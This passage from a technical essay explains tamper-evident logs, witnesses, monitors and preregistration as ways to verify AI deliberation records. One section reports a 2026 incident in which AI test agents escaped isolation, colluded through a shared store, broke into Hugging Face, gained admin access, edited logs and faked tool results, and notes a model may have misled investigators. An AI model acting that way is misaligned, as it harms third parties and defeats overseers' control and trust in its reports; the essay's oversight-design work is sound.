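Anyone who can alter an entry and keep the same root can also find a collision in the hash function, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose two records have the same number of entries and the same root, but one entry differs. Their trees have the same shape, so anyone can compare them from the top down. If the pairs of hashes that produced the two roots differ, they are a collision. If the pairs are the same, the comparison moves down to the half with the altered entry. After at most 23 steps, the comparison has either found a collision or reached the altered entry, whose two versions have the same leaf hash and are therefore a collision too. For SHA-256,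 the best known general method of finding a collision would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

The argument assumes that the hash function resists collisions even when the operator chooses both texts. The operator writes the log and could prepare two versions in advance, so it isn't enough that it's hard to find a text that matches a given hash. SHA-1, which Crosby and Wallach's prototype used, no longer resists such collisions. The argument also assumes that the reader got the log's root and size before the change. An operator who signs different roots for different readers doesn't need a collision, and the next section covers that problem.

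### Somebody has to ask

Crosby and Wallach designed their log for an untrusted log keeper. Clients send events to the log keeper, which returns a signed commitment to the whole log so far after each one. Clients must immediately pass these commitments to auditors, so that a client can't later help the log keeper remove an event. Auditors then demand proofs that particular events are still present and that later commitments extend earlier ones. The design needs at least one honest auditor. For an AI deliberation, the clients would be the programs that run the agents, and the auditors would be readers or people acting for them.

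They tested the prototype on 4 million events from the system logs of 13 departmental servers, replayed 20 times to get 80 million. On one processor core, it added 1,750 events a second, and the digital signatures took 83% of the time. With the signatures computed elsewhere, it reached 10,500 a second. The Fermat agents would have filled about six entries a second, far below either rate. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log, because each one had to be found on disk.

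Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is tamper-evident only if people audit it. If the log keeper knows nobody will check a certain commitment, it can alter whatever that commitment covers. Auditors can check a random sample, as long as every commitment has some chance of being checked. If they check 1% of commitments, a log keeper that tampers with one will probably escape detection, but one that tampers with 500 has less than a 1% chance of doing so.

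Many programs that read logs don't check the proofs. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who led a recent redesign of certificate logs, proposed a separate, optional interface for such programs in *The names tiles Static CT API extension* (2025). He described their makers as people "who demonstrably don't care about the transparency properties". He also tried to make the interface that checks signatures and inclusion as easy to use as possible, hoping that more programs would check. Programs that read deliberation records could also skip the proofs, and they would then get no more protection than they would from an ordinary file.

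### Large logs on ordinary file servers

A log keeper can compute each proof when a reader asks for it, but copies of old answers are then of little use to other readers because every request is different. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Russ Cox, 2019) proposed cutting the tree into blocks of hashes called tiles, much as online maps cut the globe into small images. The hashes are computed as before, but the reader downloads the tiles that contain the necessary ones and assembles the proof.

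The current format, documented in pkg.go.dev's *tiles* (2026), puts up to 256 hashes, or 8 kilobytes, in a tile. A full tile covers eight levels of the tree, but the log keeper stores only the lowest level because readers can compute the others. A full tile never changes, so any file server can distribute it and anyone can keep a copy. Readers check every tile against the signed root, so they don't have to trust the copies, which remain usable if the log keeper's server disappears.

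For the 6 million entries of the Fermat record, the tree would take 23,531 tiles and about 193 megabytes, compared with 24 gigabytes of text. One inclusion proof would take at most five tiles, or 28 kilobytes, which is far more than 736 bytes but still small. The reader can reuse the upper tiles for the next proof.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues website certificates, ran three tiled logs for a year with software called Sunlight. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) reports that a single server comfortably handled the writing for each log, and cites an estimated cost of about $10,000 a year for a log that Valsorda runs. Let's Encrypt then decided to close its older logs, and *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) gives the shutdown date as 28 February 2026.

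Under the 2013 specification, a log responds to each submission with a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, but it can fail to do so. Sunlight adds the entry before it responds, and the receipt includes the entry's position. If an operator logs an agent's answer this way, the answer is already in the log when the operator gets the receipt.

### Proving that something is not there

An append-only log stores entries in the order they arrive. Suppose an operator presents an entry that reads "run 5: yes" as the result of run 5. An inclusion proof confirms that the entry is in the log, but one of the other 5,999,999 entries may read "run 5: no". No inclusion or consistency proof can rule that out, so the reader would have to check every entry. Cox's design lets readers look up entries by name, but the proofs they check don't cover the lookup, so a dishonest server could return the "yes"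 and omit the "no".

Crosby and Wallach's log supports some queries of this type. Each node carries a summary of the entries below it, and the hashes cover the summaries. If the operator flags every final answer, each node's summary shows whether any entry below it is flagged. To list all final answers, the log keeper opens every flagged branch and sends only the top hash of each unflagged one, so the reader can check that no flagged entry is missing. Listing ten answers among 6 million entries would take a few hundred hashes. But an operator could log the unwelcome "no" without a flag, and the search would miss it until somebody opened that entry.

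Auditors can use the same summaries to verify that a clean-up removed no event marked for keeping. In a test on the log of 4 million events, Crosby and Wallach kept only the events from a single server, 1.92% of the total, and could discard 95.1% of the nodes in the tree. Auditors have to finish any checks that depend on the deleted parts before the clean-up, because the log keeper can't produce those proofs afterward.

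Another approach is to build a Merkle tree over entries sorted by name. To show that run 9 has no entry, the log keeper proves that the entries for runs 7 and 12 are adjacent. For 6 million entries, this takes at most 46 hashes, or 1,472 bytes. To show that run 5 has only one entry, the log keeper shows that entry along with its two neighbours. This works only if the whole tree is sorted. Otherwise, an operator could put a second, conflicting entry for run 5 among the entries for run 300, and the neighbours of the first would look normal. Somebody therefore has to check that all the entries are in order, and check again whenever the log keeper inserts new ones.

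A sparse Merkle tree avoids the sorting problem by giving each name exactly one possible place. A toy version has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and each run uses the slot with its own number. Run 2 answered "no" (29), run 5 answered "yes" (49), and an empty slot counts as 0. With the toy rule for joining hashes, the root is 535. To prove that run 6 has no entry, the log keeper sends 0 for slot 7, 50 for slots 4 and 5 together, and 932 for slots 0 to 3. The reader starts from an empty slot 6:

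1. Join slot 7 on the right: 31 × 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.
2. Join 50 on the left: 31 × 50 + 1 + 1 leaves 555.
3. Join 932 on the left: 31 × 932 + 555 + 1 leaves 535, the root.

If slot 6 held anything, these steps would give a different root, unless the operator had found a hash collision. Run 5 also can't have two answers under one root, because its slot holds a single value.

In a real sparse tree, the SHA-256 hash of the name picks the slot, so there are 2²⁵⁶ slots and almost all are empty. Nobody has to store the empty slots, because all empty branches of the same height have the same hash, and anyone can compute those 256 hashes once. A full proof has 256 hashes, or 8 kilobytes, but the log keeper can leave out the ones for empty branches. Even with 6 million filled slots, a proof then needs only about two dozen hashes, plus 32 bytes that mark which ones were left out.

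In a sparse tree, unlike in an append-only log, the operator can replace the "yes" in slot 5 with "no" and publish a new root, and a reader who looks only at the new root will find one valid answer. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu et al., 2019) considers two kinds of proof, one that an entry is present or absent and one that nobody has changed the older entries. It found that existing designs could keep only one of these small, while the other grew in proportion to the log, and it presented the first construction that keeps both small.

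An operator can also combine the two ordinary structures. It records every answer in an append-only log, builds the sparse tree from that log by a fixed rule, such as "the first answer for a run counts", and logs the sparse tree's root. An auditor must read the whole log and rebuild the sparse tree to confirm that the operator followed the rule. Other readers can then check any single run with a short proof, provided they trust an auditor who has done this.

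## Witnesses and monitors against two versions of one log

Every check in the previous section compares something with a signed root, and depends on all readers holding the same root. In a split view, a dishonest log keeper gets around these checks without changing any old entry, by keeping two versions of the log, signing the roots of both and showing them to different readers.

### Two readers, two valid logs

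The toy deliberation has seven entries, ends in "yes" and has the root 806. Suppose the operator keeps its own log and shows that version to Alice, but shows Bob a version whose last entry is "no".

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Last entry | yes (49) | no (29) |
| Inclusion proof for the last entry | 111, 42 | 111, 42 |
| Consistency proof from four entries | 500 | 480 |
| Signed root for seven entries | 806 | 786 |

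Both readers saved the root 42 when the log had four entries. Alice joins 42 and 500, gets 806 and concludes that the log has only grown. Bob joins 42 and 480, gets 786 and concludes the same. Neither can detect the deception alone, because each checks only data from their own version, and both versions are well-formed logs.

If Alice and Bob compare roots, they have two signatures from one key on different roots for the same log at seven entries. Anyone with the public key can check that pair years later, without the entries or the operator's help. Proving the conflict takes a little more work when the sizes differ. Suppose Bob's version has gained an eighth entry, "end" (23), and his root is now 683. The operator can't produce a consistency proof from Alice's 806 to Bob's 683. Anyone who has Bob's entries can show why by publishing the hashes 29, 23, 111 and 42. Together they rebuild 683.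 Without the 23, they give the root of Bob's first seven entries, which is 786, but the operator signed 806 for Alice.

Such evidence shows that one key signed two histories, but not why. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists four cases among the public logs of website certificates, all with mundane causes. One operator had reused its key for a test log, another mishandled a recovery, and a third connected a test log to live data and broke two logs.

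### Gossip between readers

The simplest remedy is gossip, in which readers exchange signed roots. Each reader keeps the latest signed root, compares it with other readers' roots, and asks the log for a consistency proof if the two roots cover logs of different sizes. In the chat-history system of Xing and colleagues, a user's own phone and laptop exchange roots over an encrypted channel. Because the server signs every root, two conflicting roots are evidence against it.

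Gossip works only if the deceived readers are in contact. A user's devices usually are, but a court in one country and a journalist in another may never compare the logs they were shown. An operator who knows who talks to whom can show each group a different version. Whoever controls a reader's internet connection, such as an authoritarian state, can also block access to honest servers.

### Countersignatures from witnesses

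*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes having outside witnesses sign each root before any reader sees it. The log publishes a list of witnesses along with its own key, sends the witnesses each new root, and attaches their countersignatures, which readers can check offline. Someone who steals the log's key must also control enough witnesses or show the forged root to an honest one.

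CoSi combines the witnesses' countersignatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a certificate log's software took a 315-line change.

The current open specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, uses separate signatures. It works as follows:

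1. The log sends the witness a new signed root, the size of the last root that the witness countersigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the old size with its own records. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it has on file.
3. The witness checks the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the old and new roots must be identical.
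4. The witness stores the new root, and only then returns a countersignature with the time.

Suppose the operator has sent Alice's version to a witness, which now holds 806. If the operator then submits Bob's 683, no proof can connect the two, so the witness refuses it. The witness may also keep the request, which carries the log's signature, as possible evidence of misconduct.

A witness needs to store only one root per log, so it can serve many logs with little storage. It must check the old size and store the new root in one step. Otherwise, if requests for roots covering seven and nine entries arrive together, the witness could store the nine-entry root and then overwrite it with the seven-entry one. It would then have no record of the last two entries, and the log could replace them. The specification recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme that should withstand quantum computers. Each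 signature is 2,420 bytes, so ten add about 24 kilobytes to every root.

### How many witnesses must cheat

A countersignature means only that the witness itself has seen no contradiction. The operator could show one version to half the witnesses and another to the rest, so readers' protection depends on how many countersignatures they demand.

Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a root with at least k countersignatures. Of the witnesses, f cheat and sign both versions, while each honest one signs at most one. The two versions need 2k signatures between them, and the witnesses can supply at most 2f + (n − f) = n + f. A split view can therefore pass only if

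f ≥ 2k − n

With ten witnesses, this gives:

| Countersignatures required | Cheating witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Requiring half the witnesses gives no protection. Requiring all ten gives the most, but a single broken server would stop the log, and cheaters could stop it by refusing to sign. To keep running without them, the log needs k to be at most n − f, and combining this with the formula gives n ≥ 3f + 1. Syta and colleagues cite the same rule, under which 1,000 colluding witnesses out of more than 3,000 could not get two histories accepted.

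The formula holds only if all readers use the same list of witnesses. If Alice relies on three witnesses and Bob on three others, the operator can show them different versions without any witness cheating. The formula also counts only the cheating witnesses needed to get both versions accepted at first. If each version has an honest witness's signature, anyone can discover the split later, provided the witnesses publish the roots they signed. To keep a version hidden from every honest witness, the operator needs k cheating witnesses. Publishing roots on a public blockchain can also give all readers the same root, with the drawbacks described earlier.

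### Monitors read the entries

Witnesses countersign a log's root without reading its entries. A monitor downloads every entry, recomputes the root and looks for entries that shouldn't be there. For the Fermat record, a witness would need at most 24 hashes per update, while a monitor would need to download all 24 gigabytes.

An attacker can hide an entry from a monitor for a while even if the log can't fork. Design notes from Sigsum (2021), a project that logs the use of signing keys, describe an attacker who controls a monitor's connection, adds a malicious entry to a properly witnessed log, and delays the monitor's view of the log. Meanwhile, the victim accepts the entry because its proof leads to a countersigned root. The timestamp on each countersignature helps, since repeatedly getting old roots may be a sign of this attack. The witness protocol leaves open how monitors should get their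 roots, but suggests that they may need more countersignatures than ordinary readers do.

### What certificate logs caught

Monitors have watched Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates, for more than a decade. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and any of the hundreds that browsers trust can issue one for any site. A criminal with a rogue certificate for a bank's address can impersonate the bank.

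On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorized. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google found it through the logs. Chrome had required logging for that class of certificate only since January. Symantec then disclosed 23 unauthorized test certificates covering five organizations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reported that Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work".

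Two years later, Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out how the browser would stop accepting certificates from Symantec's existing infrastructure. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 first rejected such certificates issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 then rejected those issued before June 2016. The decision rested on numerous problems that browser makers and others had identified, so it was only partly due to the logs.

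Authorities had little reason to expose their own mistakes until browsers forced them to. Laurie and colleagues wrote their specification intending that browsers would eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs. According to Certera, a certificate seller, Chrome extended its logging requirement to ordinary certificates in April 2018. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) explains that some websites stopped working because authorities had not followed the logging rules correctly. Certera also reports that Chrome's policy gave authorities until 15 June 2026 to start logging every final certificate, along with the preliminary version that precedes it.

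### How certificate logs failed

Ayer counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a fatal failure caused by a single wrong bit. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The monitor had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that differed from the signed one. Ayer traced the error to entry 65,562,066. He computed the entry's correct hash, flipped the hash's bits one at a time, and found that one flip produced a hash that was in the tree. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

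DigiCert couldn't repair the log. To match the wrong hash, it would have needed a different entry with that same hash, which SHA-256 makes infeasible to find. It couldn't sign a corrected root either, because a split view also produces two signed roots for the same log size. O'Brien (2021) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July.

Websites kept working because Chrome and Apple had planned for such failures. They required each certificate to have receipts from two to five logs, depending on its lifetime, and each log had to be approved when it issued its receipt. At least one of the logs also had to be approved when the browser checked the certificate. Chrome continued to count Yeti's old receipts towards the required number, but not as the receipt from a currently approved log. An operator who logs a deliberation could similarly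 register every root with several logs.

Other failures show how much monitors depend on access to the entries. In January 2022 a DigiCert log that was shutting down published 1,780 entries about a week late. According to a message in the discussion *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, valid receipts for them had circulated for seven days while no monitor could read the entries. The incident report *Oak 2022* (2022) describes a log with 370 corrupted entries, which its operators recovered from a copy that Google kept. Ayer's main advice is to issue a receipt only once the entry is in the log, as Sunlight does. He estimates that this and his other recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

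Ayer's list of causes does not include a log keeper deliberately rewriting history, although he marks four causes as unknown and probably due to software timing. Experience with certificate logs is therefore good evidence that monitors catch dishonest or careless authorities, but weaker evidence that they catch dishonest logs. It is even weaker evidence about witnesses, because browsers accept a log's receipt without any countersignature. Syta and colleagues noted that an attacker with the keys of one authority and two logs could show forged certificates to chosen victims.

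### From certificates to signed statements

Other fields have adopted the same structure. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor. Developers can search it for signatures in their name that they never made.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has generalized the idea under the name SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines its parts. An issuer, such as a software maker, signs a statement about a product. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its published rules, then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The issuer can register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts.

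The architecture became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. It requires that a service never fork its log but leaves the method open, mentioning trusted hardware, consensus protocols and cryptographic evidence as options. A companion specification, IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), defines how software communicates with such a service. It was still a draft in May.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes using the architecture for AI agents. The operator signs a record of each consequential action, such as a payment or a credit decision. An independent "evidence custodian" with no stake in the agent's behaviour keeps the log and issues the receipts. A later reader checks the hash chain and the operator's signature, and confirms that each record's sequence number is one higher than the previous record's.

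For a deliberation record, the main benefit is that a party other than the operator keeps the log. But the design doesn't require a hash of the agent's reasoning. Each agent also has its own chain, so in a project with dozens of agents, the chains don't establish the order in which the agents read one another's work. The custodian must reject records captured more than five minutes before submission, but the operator's software supplies the capture time.

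Emirdag writes that SCITT guarantees that all readers see the same version of a chain. But Emirdag's draft has no witnesses, so the guarantee depends on the custodian's honesty, which Emirdag lists among the assumptions. If the operator and custodian collude, they can rewrite the record, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party system. Readers could still expose them by comparing receipts and finding two with the same sequence number but different chain hashes. The draft is one person's proposal, not a product of the SCITT working group, and is due to expire on 15 October 2026.

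### One writer and few readers

A deliberation record differs from a certificate log in who writes it and who has an interest in it. Hundreds of authorities add certificates to the logs, and every website owner has a reason to look for its own name. The owner can easily spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered. A deliberation record has one operator, and an invented argument in it looks much like a real one.

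The closest fit among current proposals is Mih's draft *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (2026). The operator keeps the entries private and sends only signed roots to outside witnesses, at intervals announced in advance so that a missing root is noticeable. Mih stresses that a witness run by the operator is only a "replica", and that entries logged after the last witnessed root are no better protected than an ordinary file. With hourly roots, a witness to the 11-day Fermat run would have received 264 roots, with consistency proofs totaling about 200 kilobytes.

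At that price, witnesses should be easy to find. University libraries, national archives, standards bodies and rival AI companies could all serve, and the rivals would have little reason to protect a competitor. The witnesses' independence matters more than their number. Prove2Me, the Fermat project's platform, would be a poor witness for Anthropic because it has ties to an Anthropic researcher.

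Monitors are harder to find than witnesses. The people quoted in a record could check their own words, much as website owners check certificate logs for their domain names. Critics of the conclusion have a stronger motive. A philosopher whose theory the AI system rejected could search for the passages that discuss it and see whether the system dealt with the best arguments. Someone would have to pay for a full reading of six billion tokens, most of which other AI models would do. Readers would then have to trust those models, which may share the first system's blind spots.

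Xing and colleagues object that public auditing doesn't suit private conversations. The objection matters less for a deliberation meant to persuade the public, although an operator may have good reasons to withhold parts of it, such as customers' data.

No software rejects unwitnessed deliberations the way Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. A court, scientific journal or government department could refuse to consider an AI system's conclusions without countersignatures from, say, seven of ten named witnesses. But each institution would have to adopt and enforce such a rule separately, and operators could take their conclusions to less demanding audiences.

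Even without monitors, a witnessed log commits the operator to one version of the text. If a dispute arises ten years later, the parties can examine the original words, and an operator who expects that may be more careful. But as Mih points out, witnessing doesn't make false records true, and nobody will discover them until somebody reads the log. Somebody besides the operator should also keep a full copy, as Google did for the damaged Oak log, because witnesses hold only roots.

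## Missing entries and unreported runs

A witnessed log commits the operator to its contents but does not force the operator to log everything. Every root, proof and countersignature will still be valid if the operator's software discards an agent's objection before hashing it, or if the operator runs the whole deliberation sixty times and logs only the run it prefers.

A missing entry often leaves traces, because later entries may refer to it and other machines handled the text. A run that the operator never reports leaves nothing in the log, so readers have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in a plan published in advance or in the operator's computer usage.

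### Numbered entries and a closing entry

If the operator numbers its entries and signs a closing entry with the total and the last hash, readers can detect later deletions but not entries the operator never logged. In the toy record of "lie", "no" and "never", an operator who chooses not to log "never" can close with "2 entries, last hash 835", and the record will pass every check.

The numbers therefore have to come from someone other than the operator. A model provider could number its responses within each session. If the operator discards the third answer and asks again, the new answer arrives as number four, and the published record jumps from two to four. The operator can avoid this gap by opening a new session for every attempt, in which case the record is missing whole runs instead of single entries.

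A crash can also leave a record without a closing entry. A reader can't tell whether the run crashed or the operator stopped recording because they disliked where the argument was heading, so it is safest to treat such a record as incomplete. An honest operator can resume the run with an entry that cites the last one before the crash.

### Receipts that can prove a refusal

Sometimes the log keeper is the one who leaves out an entry that somebody else submitted. The inclusion promises of certificate logs, which usually set a 24-hour deadline, make this provable:

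1. The submitter sends the entry, and the log returns a signed receipt with the entry's hash and the time.
2. After the deadline, the submitter gets a newer signed root and asks for an inclusion proof.
3. If the log can't produce one, the submitter publishes the receipt and the root.

An honest log operator can refute a claim that an entry is missing with a single inclusion proof. If the entry is missing, anyone with a full copy of the log can confirm it. The evidence is stronger if the receipt includes the entry's position, as in Sunlight. If a receipt places an objection at position 4,812 and a later root has a different entry there, then the receipt, the root and the inclusion proof for the other entry together prove that the operator broke its promise, and nobody needs to read the rest of the log.

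If a log never issues a receipt, it has signed nothing, so any dispute is one party's word against the other's. The submitter can send the entry to several logs, or send it through a third party who will see the refusal.

Most entries in a deliberation record come from the operator's own software, and the operator won't complain about its own omissions. Receipts therefore mainly protect other contributors, such as an outside reviewer who files an objection. A model provider could extend this protection by refusing any request that doesn't include a receipt for the previous answer.

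### Two parties with separate logs

When an operator buys answers from a provider, the provider's systems also hold traces of the calls. If both sides log each call under the same number, readers can compare the two logs using salted hashes, so neither side has to reveal any text. If each party builds a Merkle tree in which call number n always occupies slot n, readers can start at the roots and repeatedly move down into whichever half differs. This finds a single missing call among 6 million in 23 steps.

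The chat-history system of Xing and colleagues is similar, with the user and the server both signing the account's state. Its design also addresses a server that hides entries temporarily. The server might show a user's phone an old state without the conversations added on the laptop, then add them later as if nothing had happened. Before signing a merged state, each device therefore checks whether the server withheld any of the incoming entries from an earlier update.

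The system records a prompt only together with its answer. A server could therefore suppress an unwanted answer by returning an error instead, and neither side's log would show the question. Logging each request when it is sent and each response when it arrives, as separate entries, would leave a record of any unanswered request.

Double logging fails if the two parties collude or are the same company, as in the Fermat project. It also fails if the operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own chips, since no provider sees the calls.

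### A recorder on the only route to the model

An operator that runs its own model can place a recorder in the serving path, the software that carries requests to the model and answers back. The recorder saves each request before it reaches the model and each answer before anyone else sees it. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anjay Friedman of the RAND Corporation led a discussion of how to log all inputs and outputs securely, so that outsiders could later sample the log and recompute the outputs.

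Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping logs than storage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, estimates that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost and delay of running the model. But prompts may contain medical or classified information, and some companies promise customers that they will keep no data. The paper suggests keeping data for only a few days, or letting the data's owners hold the logs and produce them on request.

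It also suggests keeping only a random sample of records. The operator must not be able to influence which records are sampled. If a rule keeps every record whose hash falls in a certain range, an operator can make tiny changes to a record until its hash falls outside that range. The paper instead recommends that the verifier choose blindly from a list of hashes the operator has already handed over.

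A recorder logs only what passes through it, so whoever controls the machines can avoid it by loading a second copy of the weights elsewhere and connecting to that copy directly. Recorders inside protected hardware, covered in later sections, are harder to bypass. A recorder also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. If the disk fills up, the software must either stop the model or let unlogged text through, and a company with paying customers will be tempted to keep the model running.

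### What outsiders could check after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn from a record that OpenAI itself supplied. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

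They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a copy of the whole board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators now had two records of the same events, because each message on the board should match an action in some agent's transcript. They sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI searched harder and traced six, then ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of the vulnerabilities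 involved.

OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. With about 1,300 transcripts, METR repeated the test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. It matched six more to an agent but not to an action (its own breakdown lists seven), and could not identify the author of one. METR concluded that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of this activity. With one message in 100 unmatched to any agent, the true rate could still be almost 5% at the 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 of the board's 63,000 ordinary messages.

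Some of the gaps came from resets, which returned an agent and its workspace to an earlier state and erased the record of what it had done since then. Two of the sampled messages, both from the same agent, fell into such gaps. The agent later noticed messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

The test could reveal missing transcripts, but not messages missing from the board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the board much but could not rule it out. Some agents had also shared files through outside services. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, which excluded earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May.

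The investigators could not query OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no sign of redaction. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the tracing and reading. Copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled METR.

The case also shows why a recorder should be out of agents' reach. Many agents edited the log files in their own workspaces, but this didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Tool results were easier to fake. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had made a tool call appear to return something it hadn't, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR learned only on its third visit, when it had the fuller set of transcripts, that these fakes had succeeded.

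OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If OpenAI had recorded a numbered opening and closing entry for each one in a log the agents couldn't reach, METR could have counted the missing transcripts instead of estimating their number. Before this investigation, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for "NTSB-level access", meaning the access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

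### The arithmetic of selection

Private selection works even for conclusions that a model rarely reaches. If each run reaches the wanted conclusion with probability p, the chance that at least one of N separate runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each independent run has probability p of producing the answer an operator wants, the chance of getting that answer at least once in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 95% when p = 0.05 and N = 60. To collect k agreeing runs, the operator needs k/p runs on average. If p is 0.3, five agreeing runs take about 17 attempts, and the operator discards the other 12 or so.

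| Chance that one run reaches the conclusion | Private runs for a 95% chance of at least one | Average number of runs to collect five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 17 |
| 5% | 59 | 100 |
| 1% | 299 | 500 |

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model reaches some moral conclusion 90% of the time or only 30%, and the operator publishes five runs that all reach it. If these were the only runs, the chance of this result would be 59% in the first case (0.9⁵) and 0.24% in the second (0.3⁵). The result would be 243 times likelier at the higher rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. But if the operator kept running the model until five runs reached the conclusion, and published only those, it would have got five in both cases, so they give the reader no reason to favour either rate.

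An operator can report runs selectively without meaning to cheat. Long runs often go wrong, and someone has to decide which ones were spoiled by a bug or a misunderstood prompt. If that person has read the conclusions, they are more likely to look for bugs in the runs that surprised them.

### Registering the runs in advance

Preregistration removes this freedom by fixing the plan before any run starts. For an AI deliberation, the plan would include the number of runs, the prompts, the weight commitment, the settings, a deadline and a rule for turning a long text into a verdict. The operator puts the plan in a witnessed log and numbers each planned run. An operator who doesn't want to reveal the prompts yet can log a salted commitment to them.

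The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%) did. By then, researchers had to declare the main outcome in advance on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

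This is a before-and-after comparison of a few dozen trials, so something other than registration may have caused the drop. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new drug to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos as the comparison explained the drop. In 12 of the 25 later trials, there was a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. Without registration, the researchers could have presented those benefits as the main result. Someone reporting a deliberation that touches on twenty moral questions could also choose the main result afterward, so the plan should say in advance which question counts.

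Registering a trial doesn't ensure that researchers report its outcomes as planned. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that only nine reported their outcomes properly. On average, the trials left out about two-fifths of their planned outcomes and added five undeclared ones.

Readers need a fixed rule for counting registered runs that are never published. Suppose an operator registers ten runs, each with a 30% chance of returning "yes", and may omit up to five by reporting them as crashes. The chance that it can publish five runs that all returned "yes" is 15%, compared with 0.24% if it had registered only five and had to publish them all. Readers can remove this advantage by counting every unreported run as a "no". Five reported "yes" verdicts from ten registered runs would then support only the claim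 that at least five of the ten returned "yes". An operator could also register sixty plans of one run each and draw attention to a single one. To catch this, readers must be able to look up everything the operator has registered, and they must know which registry is the official one.

A registered plan is no evidence that the operator did no private runs beforehand. Those runs don't change the odds of a fresh one, so an operator with a 5% chance per run of getting the conclusion it wants still has a 5% chance on the registered run. It can raise those odds only by reusing a seed that it knows will work, or by using the private runs to find a prompt that makes that conclusion more likely. A later section covers defences against both.

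### Counting the computation

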